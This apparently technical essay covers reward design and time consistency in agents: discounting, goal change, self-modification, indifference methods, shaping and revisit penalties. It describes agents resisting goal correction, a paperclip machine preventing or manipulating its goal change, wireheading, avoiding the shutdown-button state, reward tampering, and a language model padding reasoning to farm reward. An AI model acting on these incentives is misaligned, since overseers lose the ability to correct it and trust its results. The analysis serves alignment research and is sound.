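With κ = 0.2, the $100 is worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3 when the first payment is 30 days away. On the day of that payment, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 91.7. The preference reverses once the first payment is less than five days away, although neither the amounts nor the dates have changed. With ordinary discounting by γ per day, the extra day always multiplies the value by γ, so at every distance the agent prefers the $110 if γ is above about 0.91 and the $100 if γ is below it.

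Strotz showed that when discounting depends on how far away a date is, plans stay consistent only if the discount rate is constant. With a constant rate, a person who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will make the same division in 1957.

Lattimore and Hutter extend this to agents whose discounting changes with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent, meaning that its later choices match its earlier plans in every environment, if and only if for each k there is a number α(k) such that

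d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent may multiply all its remaining weights by the same number, since this leaves its choices unchanged, but it must not change their proportions.

If the weight given to a day depends only on how far away the day is, the weight given on day 2 to day t + 1 equals the weight given on day 1 to day t. Consistency requires that day-2 weight also to equal α(2) times the weight given on day 1 to day t + 1. Each day-1 weight is therefore the previous one divided by α(2), which gives Strotz's result that the discount rate must be constant.

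An agent can give rewards on different dates any weights and still be consistent over time, as long as it doesn't change the weights later. An agent that counts rewards only until a fixed retirement date is consistent, but one that always looks ten days ahead is not. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime for this reason, and describes time inconsistency as bad planning by an agent that wrongly predicts its own actions. The agent that values A on odd days and B on even days is also consistent if it discounts at a constant rate.

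Inconsistency can make an agent lose its entire reward. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a single reward now or wait for a slightly larger one. The reward is 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 3/4 on the third step. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step. It never settles, but only because it never collects its reward. Small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, do limited damage.

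Strotz describes two strategies for an agent that knows it will change its mind. One is precommitment, which removes or penalizes later options, as when people join savings clubs despite low returns. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that the agent will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game between the agent's present and future selves. They prove that under mild conditions such a game always has an equilibrium, a plan in which no self would gain by deviating alone. But there may be several equilibria with different returns. The agent that waits forever has two. In one it takes the 1/2 at once, and in the other it waits a step for the 2/3.

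### Preventing, exploiting or choosing a change

The same problem arises when the agent's goal changes, rather than its weight on future rewards. A commenter on Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* gives an example in which the agent plays X or Y, its goal changes, and it plays X or Y again.

| Moves | Value under the first goal | Value under the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| X, X | 10 | −1 |
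| X, Y | −1 | 10 |
| Y, X | 0 | 0 |
| Y, Y | 1 | 1 |

An agent that judges by its first goal and ignores the coming change plays X, expecting to play X again and get 10. After the change it plays Y instead, and the result is worth −1 under the first goal. An agent that foresees the change plays Y first, because its later self will also play Y, and gets 1. It could get 10 by preventing the change, so prevention is worth up to 9 units. An agent that judges by whichever goal is in force at the end plays X and then Y, and gets 10 under the second goal.

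A commenter on *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* lists what a machine built to make paperclips might do if it learned that its goal would change in a year or two. It would first try to prevent the change. If that failed, it could use what it knows about its later self, for example by putting money in an account that opens only after a certain number of paperclips have been made. It could also build other paperclip-making machines, or make as many paperclips as possible before the change, regardless of what happens to it afterwards.

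An agent that can choose its next goal may have the opposite incentive. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value of 1. The paper compares three kinds of agent:

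- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the function it will have then. It makes the replacement, since no other plan can score higher.
- An "ignorant" agent uses today's function and assumes that its later selves will too. It is indifferent to the replacement, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses today's function but predicts what its later selves will actually do. It refuses, because a later self that is always satisfied would win fewer games.

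Changing the goal can produce the stagnation that the designer wanted to avoid. In the three-room world, a hedonistic agent in A could give itself a function that gives 5 for staying there. If the new function applied at once, the agent's return from staying would be 50, compared with 48 for walking to C, so it would stay in the worst of the three rooms. Heinisch discusses a more extreme case, the "Simpleton Gambit" of Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which an agent gets maximal utility in exchange for taking the same default action forever. An agent that adds up the scores from whichever goal is in force at each step accepts this trade if the later gain outweighs the loss under its present goal.

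The realistic agent avoids this trap but protects its present goal. Hibbard proved that an agent that changes itself only when this strictly increases its expected utility will change neither its utility function nor its discounting. Everitt and colleagues extend the result to agents that may break ties in any way, showing that such an agent's later actions remain optimal by its original goal however it changes itself.

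Designers may not want this much stability. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist attempts to correct a mistaken goal. If its goal was supposed to change as it learned, it would have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It might also remove a random exploration routine, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. A designer may have added that routine, or a schedule of new goals, to keep the agent from settling.

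### Averaging over present and future goals

One proposed fix is to count future goals as well as the present one. A commenter on *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* suggests giving each possible future goal a probability and maximising expected utility across all of them. The post's author objects that an agent able to influence its future goals could then choose whichever goals were most likely to be satisfied.

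The philosopher Simon Goldstein works through a version of this idea based on Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. A machine has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1 unit. It can keep this goal and make 500 more, or switch to a goal that values each staple at 10 units and make 500 staples. Keeping the goal is worth 1,000 under both the present and future functions. Switching is worth 500 under the present function and 5,000 under the future one, for an average of 2,750. A machine that uses the average therefore switches, while one that used only its present function would refuse.

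But the result depends on the 10 units per staple. Multiplying all of an ordinary agent's utilities by ten leaves its choices unchanged, but here, multiplying the new goal's utilities by ten gives that goal ten times as much influence. Goldstein points out that the machine could "sweeten" its own goal by valuing each paperclip at 10 units, or manipulate people into making that change.

Goldstein considers giving less weight to future functions with higher values. For the machine to be indifferent between paperclips and staples, the present function's weight w must satisfy

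500w + 5,000(1 − w) = 1,000,

so w is 8/9, or about 89 per cent. At 100 units per staple, w would have to be about 99 per cent. This removes the incentive to sweeten the goal, but it also removes the reason to accept a new one, since the machine is now indifferent.

The other suggestion is to count future goals only for actions that take little effort. A machine would then accept a change that people offered, but would ignore the benefits of an elaborate plan to obtain one. This works only if people can make unauthorised changes difficult. Goldstein acknowledges that the machine might still manipulate people in small, easy ways, and that a series of easy steps can add up to a difficult plan.

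### Ignoring the change or compensating for it

An agent can also plan as if its goal will never change. In a 2021 paper on tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent on a grid that mistakenly earns reward for collecting rocks. Visiting the user would correct its goal to collecting diamonds, and stepping on certain tiles would change its reward settings. A standard reward-maximising agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both. An agent that uses its present reward function but anticipates the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that uses its present reward function and plans as if it will never change neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, so it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

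The last agent's advantage depends on assumptions. For example, the reward function must not affect the world directly. It might do so if other people could read it and used it to decide whether to cooperate with the agent. This agent may also waste effort, for instance by moving rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. It also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents.

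*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) achieves a similar effect by compensating the agent. In its example, a robot gives wristbands to concert-goers it thinks are adults, then serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot maximises the combined reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband to serve more drinks. Its expected reward is then 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people it thinks are adults.

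The solution is a one-time payment just after the switch from the first reward function, R, to the second, R′:

compensation = best expected future reward under R − expected future reward under R′.

For example, if the agent could have expected 50 more reward under R but expects only 20 under R′, it receives 30. If it had prepared for the switch and raised its expected reward under R′ to 60, it would instead lose 10. The payment and the expected reward under R′ add up to 50 either way, so the agent gains nothing by preparing. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards. The robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves drinks to everyone wearing one.

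Compensation doesn't ensure a good result under the first goal. In the game with X and Y, a compensated agent plays X as if it could play X again, then plays Y after its goal changes. The result is worth −1 under the first goal, compared with 1 if the agent had planned for the change.

The compensation is also fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it, so the agent has no incentive to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward under R′, which should make the arrangement more stable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds another weakness in a simple form of compensation for shutdown. If the compensation matches only what the agent could expect after reaching the state where someone can press the shutdown button, the agent may still gain by avoiding that state. It may also fail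 to build the same arrangement into agents it creates.

### Refining a goal over time

Skalse and Shovelain consider agents that start with an imperfect goal and improve it. An agent that judged plans by its present utility function would resist improvement, while one that judged them by the function it will have later would be encouraged to choose a function that is easy to maximise. They suggest a procedure that produces a sequence of functions U₁, U₂, U₃, … approaching a limit U∞. The agent tries to maximise U∞ from the start, even though it doesn't yet know U∞ exactly.

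In one example, simulated human brains spend years working out what people value, then pass their best guess and their notes to the next group. The agent can use any evidence about the procedure's eventual result without having to run it, and in the meantime choose actions that are good under most of the plausible answers.

This agent's goal stays fixed while its beliefs about that goal change, so it can accept new information without treating its future self as an opponent. Everitt and colleagues describe a related design that tries to learn what its user intended. In the grid example, it visits the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. But it might also pressure the user for more information, or ignore a correct update that it wrongly considers uninformative.

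Skalse and Shovelain list further problems with their approach. The sequence must converge to the goal the designers intended. The approach also requires a more capable agent than the reinforcement-learning systems of the time. If the procedure uses only information available at the start, it may lack necessary facts, such as ones about the human brain that haven't been discovered yet. But if it can request new evidence, such as a survey, the agent could influence the answers and therefore its own goal.

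Refining the goal doesn't prevent stagnation either. If the refinements converge to a fixed reward for the present state, the agent will stagnate once it has learned that reward well enough.

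## Penalising a return to earlier values

A designer can also keep the same goal throughout and compare the agent's current value with its earlier values. Suppose an agent starts at 0 and can move to any value v from 0 to 10 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the reward at each step is v, the agent goes straight to 10 and stays there, for a return of 100.

A designer who wants continued improvement might instead base the reward on the change in v, on increases only, or only on the amount by which v exceeds its previous maximum. The table shows the reward for three plans under each rule.

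| Plan | Pay v | Pay the change | Pay rises only | Pay new records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 10 and stay | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate between 10 and 0 | 52.6 | 5.3 | 52.6 | 10 |
| Go to 10, then drop to 0 for good | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

### Paying for the change in value

Write v₀ for the starting value, v₁ for the agent's first choice, and so on. If step t pays vₜ − vₜ₋₁, the total over n steps without discounting is

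(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (vₙ − vₙ₋₁) = vₙ − v₀.

The sum telescopes because every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the final value matters, so an agent that stays at 0 for 99 steps and jumps to 10 on the hundredth earns the same total reward as one that jumps to 10 immediately and stays there.

With discounting, the cancellation is only partial. Let G = v₁ + γv₂ + γ²v₃ + … be the original return over an endless run. The plus terms add up to G. The minus terms add up to v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …, which is v₀ + γG. The new return is therefore

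G − (v₀ + γG) = (1 − γ)G − v₀.

The agent can't change v₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so whatever plan maximises the original return also maximises the new one. With γ = 0.9 and a starting value of 0, every plan's new return is exactly a tenth of its original return. Once at 10, the agent gets no reward for staying, but it stays because dropping to 0 would give a reward of −10 immediately, and climbing back would give 10 a step later, worth only 9 after discounting.

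A reward for improvement produces an agent that reaches the maximum and stops. The reward is Markov, although it appears to depend on history, because its value at each step depends only on the latest move.

### Why shaping preserves the optimum

The change rule is closely related to reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to guide a learning agent towards a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that leaves the optimal policies as they were. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

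F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives a short proof. It starts from Bellman's equation and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. In a world without chance, the result can be written as

V(s) − Φ(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + F + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))].

This is Bellman's equation for the shaped reward R + F, with V − Φ as its solution. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

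Shaping can still make learning much easier. In the three-room world, the best available returns were 48 from A and 50 from B or C. If the designer uses these as the potentials, the shaped reward for moving from A to B is 3 + 0.9 × 50 − 48 = 0. Moving from B to C and staying in C also give 0, and every other move gives less. For example, staying in A gives −3.8, and moving from C back to B gives −2. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because any mistake lowers the next reward. It also learns to settle in C sooner.

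The change rule splits into a shaping term and a remainder:

vₜ − vₜ₋₁ = (γvₜ − vₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)vₜ.

The first part has the form F, with v as the potential. Over an infinite run it adds up to −v₀ whatever the agent does. Only the second part, a tenth of the original reward, affects which plan the agent prefers.

*HarnessMDP* (2026), which concerns the software that surrounds language models, states the theorem for runs of fixed length without discounting. The potential may change over time but must be 0 at the end, so that the shaped return equals the original return minus a constant. If the designer leaves the final potential in place, it remains in the return and gives the agent a reason to end the run in a state with a high potential.

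Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, keep that final term on purpose. They trained language-model agents on long computer tasks, such as turning six months of messy retail data into a clean database. A hidden answer key scores the agent's files after every turn, from 0 to 1, and the score falls if the agent destroys finished work. The agent earns a quarter of each change in the score, plus 1 if it submits files that pass a strict check. The changes telescope, so the total is

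1 if the attempt passes + 0.25 × final score.

The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so it provides no learning signal when they all receive the same reward. If an agent solves a task 5 per cent of the time and only success is rewarded, there is about a 66 per cent chance that all eight attempts in a group fail. The progress score gives failed attempts more reward the further they got. Partial progress never outranks success, because a passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25.

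One of the resulting models solved 28 per cent of the tasks in a computing and mathematics benchmark within five attempts, 65 per cent more than the model it started from. The training used new tasks as well as the new reward, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone. Hu and colleagues also point out that two attempts that reach the same files by different routes receive the same total reward. This suits tasks with a correct final state, but it doesn't help a designer who cares about the route, because the intermediate terms cancel out of the sum.

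### Paying only for rises

A designer might drop the penalty for falls because it seems needlessly discouraging. The reward at each step is then vₜ − vₜ₋₁ if v has risen, and zero otherwise. The agent can now repeatedly jump to 10 and fall back to 0 without penalty. Over 100 steps without discounting, this gives a total reward of 500, compared with 10 for going to 10 and staying there, but it lowers the average value of v from 10 to 5.

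The telescoping sum explains the failure. Total rises minus total falls must equal vₙ − v₀, so

total rises = vₙ − v₀ + total falls.

The final value can add at most 10 to the agent's reward, but falls in value can add any amount, so the designer is in effect rewarding the agent for letting the value fall.

A partial deduction may not stop an agent from lowering a value so that it can raise it again. Suppose each unit of rise adds 1 to the reward, each unit of fall subtracts c, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent lets the value drop from 10 to 0, it loses 10c now and gains 10 on the next step, which is worth 9 after discounting. The cycle gives a net gain whenever c is below 0.9. A higher discount factor requires a larger deduction, and without discounting, only the full deduction of 1 per unit removes the gain.

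Klassen's slides show the same fault in a row of states that leads to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back now gives a total of 3 − 2 = 1, and since there is no discounting, an agent that repeats this forever can collect more than any finite reward at the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 for each backward move, as a potential function would require, the total for the round trip is −2 again.

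This happened in a 1998 experiment, quoted by Klassen, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" of this kind to extra rewards that do not come from a potential.

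Language models can farm rewards in a similar way. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems. The model received a reward for a correct answer, plus a score from a second model for each step of its reasoning. It learned to pad its solutions with needless steps. In one sample, it worked through a question about a number sequence and then added steps such as "ready" and "nothing". These scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but the total return reached 146.

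Gao and colleagues fixed this with a telescoping sum. Each step's reward is its own score minus the next step's score, so the total equals the first step's score however many steps follow. They also tried capping the step scores at 0. The table gives accuracy on a standard mathematics test.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
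| Correct answers plus step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answers plus capped differences | 31.4% |

The step-score result comes from the first pass through the training data because performance got much worse in later passes. Taking differences removed the incentive to pad and undid the damage to performance, but the model still did only about as well as one that learned from correct answers alone.

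Bonuses without such a guarantee can still be useful. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one world, the agent succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time without extra rewards and 97.6 per cent with a reward function the language model had revised in response to test runs. In another, a reward function written in a single attempt lowered the average success rate from 64 to 38 per cent, though results varied widely between runs.

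One warning sign in those test runs was a high reward with a low success rate, which suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing the task. Wang and colleagues note that a bonus given on every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. A bonus given only once can't accumulate, but it can still change which run scores highest. For example, a single bonus of 2 for picking up a key would justify a detour with a penalty of 1, even if the door is already open.

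### Paying only for new records

One way to stop the cycle is to reward each level only once. The designer records the highest value so far, and the agent's reward is the amount by which v exceeds it. An agent that goes from 0 to 4, back to 1 and then up to 7 receives rewards of 4, 0 and 3. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the highest value reached minus the starting value, so their total can't exceed 10.

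The cap removes the gain from cycling, but it also removes any reason to stay at the highest value. Once the agent has reached 10, every later step gives a reward of 0 whatever it does, so staying at 10, alternating between 10 and 0, and falling to 0 for good are all optimal. If holding a high value used energy, and this reduced the reward by even 0.01 per step, the agent would reach 10 once and then fall to 0 for good.

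Rewarding an agent for setting new records works well for a search whose results the designer can store. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of drug discovery, where an agent searches through molecules and only the best one in the run matters. A poor molecule after a good one does no harm, because the chemist keeps the good one. The rule is much less suitable for running a factory or managing a patient's health, where the present condition matters and a better one in the past doesn't make up for it.

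The record also changes which risks are worth taking. *To the Max* (2024) points out that when only the highest reward counts, the best decision depends on the highest reward so far as well as the present state. Suppose an agent on its last step can take a sure 5 or toss a coin for 8 or 0. If its record is 0, the sure 5 is better, because the toss averages 4. If its record is 6, the sure 5 leaves it at 6, while the toss leaves it at 8 or 6, an average of 7.

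The agent has to remember only one number, the record itself, whereas the rule "never the same room twice" required a list of every room visited. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same fix, adding memory to the state and adjusting the rewards, to other objectives that aren't sums, such as the lowest bandwidth along a network path.

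A designer can discourage the collapse by charging the agent whenever it is below its record. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training language models to write programs over several attempts, includes a term of this kind:

0.1 × (pass rate of the new program − best earlier pass rate).

If an earlier program passed 80 per cent of its tests and a new one passes 60 per cent, the term is −0.02. In the example with v, the equivalent reward is v minus the record. An agent that falls from 10 to 0 receives −10 on every step it stays at 0, while one that stays at 10 receives 0. This prevents the collapse, but the agent settles at 10 again, as it did under the original reward.

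*COBALT* also rewards correctness in stages instead of in proportion to the pass rate. In preliminary studies, a proportional reward encouraged models to settle for partly correct programs when better ones were still available.

### Charging for repeated values

A revisit penalty discourages repetition directly, whereas the rules so far reward progress. Suppose the agent can choose only whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the reward at each step is the chosen number v, minus a fixed penalty λ (lambda) if v already occurs in the history. The run is long, rewards are not discounted, and the starting value doesn't count as a visit.

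With λ = 4, the first visit to 10 gives a reward of 10 and every later visit gives 6. First visits to 9, 8 and 7 give more than 6, so after 10 the agent visits each of them once, in that order. A first visit to 6 would give the same reward as a repeat of 10, and lower numbers would give less, so the agent then returns to 10 and stays there, receiving 6 per step.

Over 100 steps this plan earns 34 + 96 × 6 = 610, compared with 604 for going to 10 and never leaving. The penalty leads the agent to spend only three steps at other values, for a gain of 6. Without discounting, the rule allows those steps at the start, at the end or anywhere in between.

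For any λ up to 10, the agent visits each number above 10 − λ once and then stays at 10, receiving a reward of 10 − λ per step. A larger λ makes the agent visit new numbers for longer, but not forever, because there are only eleven. Once the agent has used them all, every choice carries the same penalty, so the reward is v − λ, which ranks the numbers exactly as v does. A penalty that grew with each visit would instead keep changing the ranking.

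With λ = 12, repeating 10 gives a reward of −2. Every new number gives at least 0, so the agent goes through all eleven, down to 0, and earns a total of 55. After that, every option gives a negative reward, and the best is to repeat 10 and lose 2 per step forever. The agent's total is below zero by step 39 and reaches −123 by step 100.

If the agent could be switched off, and being off counted as 0 per step, it would prefer being off to continuing. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment and receives a reward of 0 at every step after the run ends. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes any available action that is certain to end the run. If rewards are never negative and the agent can still expect a reward above 0, it avoids such actions.

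Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged only if the agent can't end the run. Adding 3 per step for the agent with λ = 12 would not change how it ranks the numbers, but it would then earn 1 per step at the end of its tour, so its optimal policy would be to keep running. A designer who chooses λ to produce the right amount of variety may therefore unintentionally determine whether the agent continues.

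The rule also depends on what counts as the same value. Suppose the agent can choose values in increments of 0.001 and the rule checks only for exact matches. With λ = 4, the agent spends 4,000 steps moving down through the values above 6 (10, 9.999, 9.998 and so on), then returns to 10 permanently. With unlimited precision, it could stay within a thousandth of 10 forever and never repeat a value. Rounding the values before comparing them prevents this, but the designer then has to decide how large a difference must be to count.

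### A fixed payment for each record

A similar problem arises if the designer gives a fixed reward for each new record, whatever its size. Suppose each record earns a reward of 1 and the smallest step the agent can take is 0.01. An agent that jumps from 0 to 10 sets one record and earns 1, while an agent that climbs to 10 in steps of 0.01 sets 1,000 records and earns 1,000.

Discounting doesn't remove the incentive to creep. With γ = 0.9, creeping is worth almost 10 to the agent, compared with 1 for jumping. The designer loses about half the possible value. Over the 1,000 steps of the climb, v adds up to 5,005, whereas an agent that jumped to 10 at once and stayed there would have produced 10,000.

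A smaller minimum step makes this worse. If there is no minimum, the agent can choose 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.000875 and so on, halving its distance to 0.001 each time. It sets a record on every step and earns the highest possible return without ever reaching 0.001.

Rewarding the agent for how much each record exceeds the previous one, as before, removes the incentive to creep. The undiscounted total is then 10 whether the agent creeps or jumps. With γ = 0.9, creeping is worth only 0.1 because most of the climb comes late, so the agent jumps.

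### Workers whose targets follow their output

Economists know a related problem as the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the use of present performance to help set future targets as "an almost universal feature of economic planning". An enterprise therefore has to weigh the higher earnings from doing well today against the harder target it will face later. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, recalls the standard example of Soviet factories, where planners responded to a met or exceeded plan by raising the target for the following years, which reduced the manager's incentive to produce more. Bhaskar notes that the problem also arises in capitalist firms.

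The telescoping identity gives a simple version of the ratchet. Suppose a factory produces v units per period, and its bonus is its output minus its previous output. This is the change rule, in which last period's result serves as the target. Now suppose effort costs 0.2 for each unit produced. With a fixed target, each unit brings in 1 and costs 0.2, so the factory produces 10. With the moving target and γ = 0.9, its return is

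0.1G − v₀ − 0.2G = −0.1G − v₀.

The factory now does best by producing nothing. Each extra unit is still worth 1 today, but it raises tomorrow's target by 1, so its net value is only 0.1, which is less than the effort it takes.

This limits the earlier result that the change rule does not alter the optimum. The result holds if the rule applies to everything the agent gains and loses. If the rule covers output but not effort, it shrinks the reward for output to a tenth and leaves the penalty for effort at full size. An artificial agent would have the same problem if its designers rewarded changes in performance but penalised the full amount of energy or computing time it used.

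A target that moves more slowly does less harm. If it moves only halfway from its old level to the latest output, an extra unit is worth about 0.18, still too little to justify the effort. If it moves a tenth of the way, an extra unit is worth about 0.53 and the factory produces 10 again. But the target was moved to press the factory to improve, and a target that barely moves puts little pressure on it.

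In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran experiments on workers who might expect firms to respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. They found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. An artificial agent normally has one designer and can't take its skills elsewhere, so its situation is closer to the case without competition.

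The creeping agent holds back for a similar reason. If it jumps to 10 today, it sets a record that it can never beat. Unlike many workers in models of the ratchet effect, it isn't protecting private information about its ability. It would creep even if the designer knew it could reach 10, because the reward rule makes creeping the best plan.

### When there is no best plan

Under each of these rules, an optimal plan exists as long as the agent chooses from finitely many values. A rule that demands endless improvement can leave the agent with no optimal plan. Suppose the agent earns v on each step that sets a new record and nothing on any other step, with γ = 0.9. It has to keep rising to keep earning, but it also earns more at higher values.

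If the smallest step is 0.01, the agent's best plan is to start at 9.57, just below the top, and rise by 0.01 per step until it reaches 10. This takes 44 steps and is worth about 95.6, after which the agent can earn nothing more.

If v can be any number between 0 and 10, the agent can keep setting records by taking smaller and smaller steps. Starting at 9 and halving the distance to 10 on every step would give a return of about 98.2, and starting at 9.99 would give about 99.98. Starting at exactly 10 gives only 10, because no later step can set a record. Returns can get arbitrarily close to 100, but no plan reaches it, so for every plan there is a better one. A revisit penalty with unlimited precision also leaves no best plan, since the agent can always do better by staying a little closer to 10 without repeating a value.

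An agent with only two actions can face the same problem if the run is endless. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agent can act or wait at each step. The first time it acts, on step t, it gets an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, and it gets nothing on any other step. The reward is 0.5 if it first acts on step 2, 0.9 on step 10 and 0.99 on step 100. Acting one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever gets 0.

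This is a version of the problem often called the procrastination paradox. Lattimore and Hutter's agent also waited forever, but only because it looked one step ahead and kept changing its plans. Here, no best plan exists, even for an agent that weighs the entire future correctly and keeps the same preferences throughout. If the agent compares acting now with acting later at every step, it waits every time and gets the worst possible result.

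Wyeth and Hutter extend the theoretical agent AIXI from sums of rewards to utility functions over whole histories. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, they require the utility function to be continuous. This means that, for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories sharing its first n steps must both approach its own utility as n grows. Events in the very distant future can therefore change the utility only very slightly.

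The waiting agent's utility function fails this condition. The history in which the agent never acts has a utility of 0. But for every n, some histories match it for the first n steps, then include an action, and have utilities arbitrarily close to 1. The highest utility among the matching histories therefore does not approach 0 as n grows.

If utility is continuous, an optimal policy exists. To see why, take an infinite sequence of policies whose returns approach the best possible level. There are finitely many actions and observations at each step, so infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first step, infinitely many of those must also agree on the second, and so on. The choices they agree on at each step define a limiting policy. Because utility is continuous, this policy earns the limit of the returns, so it is optimal. Utility in the example is not continuous. The plans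 "act on step 10", "act on step 100" and "act on step 1,000" approach the plan "never act", and their returns approach 1, but "never act" returns 0.

Ordinary discounting repairs this example. With γ = 0.9, an agent that waits more than n steps can earn at most 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0. Acting on step 4 is then best, with a return of about 0.55. Discounting doesn't repair the rule that gives a reward of v for each new record when v can take any value, because the agent then has infinitely many choices at each step. Plans that start closer and closer to 10 have returns approaching 100, but the plan they approach, staying at 10, earns only 10, so no plan is optimal. A minimum step size restores an optimum but limits the number of records, so the improvement has to end.

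A designer can also let the agent accept a plan that is good enough. The waiting agent could settle for any plan within 0.001 of the upper limit, such as acting on step 1,000, but it must then stick to that plan. If it reconsiders on step 1,000 and again looks for a plan slightly better than acting at once, it will find one and wait.

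## Paying less for each repeated state

A fixed revisit penalty is the same for an agent's hundredth visit to a state as for its second, so it stops affecting the agent's choices once every option carries it. Designers can instead make the reward for a state shrink with each visit. Researchers developed most rewards of this kind to help agents explore, so many experiments measure whether an agent finds a hidden goal, not whether it keeps moving afterwards.

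### Counting visits

The simplest version adds a bonus to the ordinary reward r(s) for being in state s:

total reward = r(s) + α/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to s, including the current one, and α scales the bonus. With α = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.71 on the second, 0.58 on the third, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

This bonus delays settling but does not prevent it. Suppose the three rooms all open onto each other, later rewards count in full and α = 10. A visit to C always gives more than 5. The kth visit to B gives 3 + 10/√k, which exceeds 5 only for the first 24 visits, and a visit to A gives more than 5 only the first six times. The best plan therefore includes at most 30 steps outside C, however long the run. The last trip to B becomes worthwhile only after almost 59,000 visits to C. If the rooms gave no reward of their own, the agent would keep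 rotating among all three for a bonus that shrinks towards zero.

Designers also have to decide when to reset the count. Training usually consists of many separate attempts, called episodes. A lifetime count covers all of them, while an episode count returns to zero at the start of each. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two in small dungeon games where the agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N, and the episode bonus was 1 for the first visit to a location in that episode and 0 afterwards. The table gives the average reward over five training runs. A score near 1 means near-perfect play, and scores without a bonus were close to 0.

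| Game | Lifetime count | Episode count |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms, same map every episode | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Rooms, 3 maps | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Rooms, 10 maps | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Rooms, new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Corridors, same map every episode | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The lifetime bonus counts visits on earlier maps, so an agent that has often visited the top-left corner gets almost no bonus for going there on a new map, even if the goal is there. The episode bonus has the opposite problem because it ignores earlier episodes. If an episode is just long enough to walk down one of ten corridors, every corridor gives the same bonus each time. The agent has no incentive to try a different corridor in the next episode, so its chance of choosing the right one is one in ten.

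Henaff and colleagues then multiplied the two bonuses, which gave 0.83 on the ever-changing rooms and 0.91 on the corridors. Adding them worked less well on a larger set of tasks. The researchers suggest that the lifetime bonus shrinks during training while the episode bonus keeps resetting, so the episode bonus comes to dominate the sum.

### Diminishing returns for similar states

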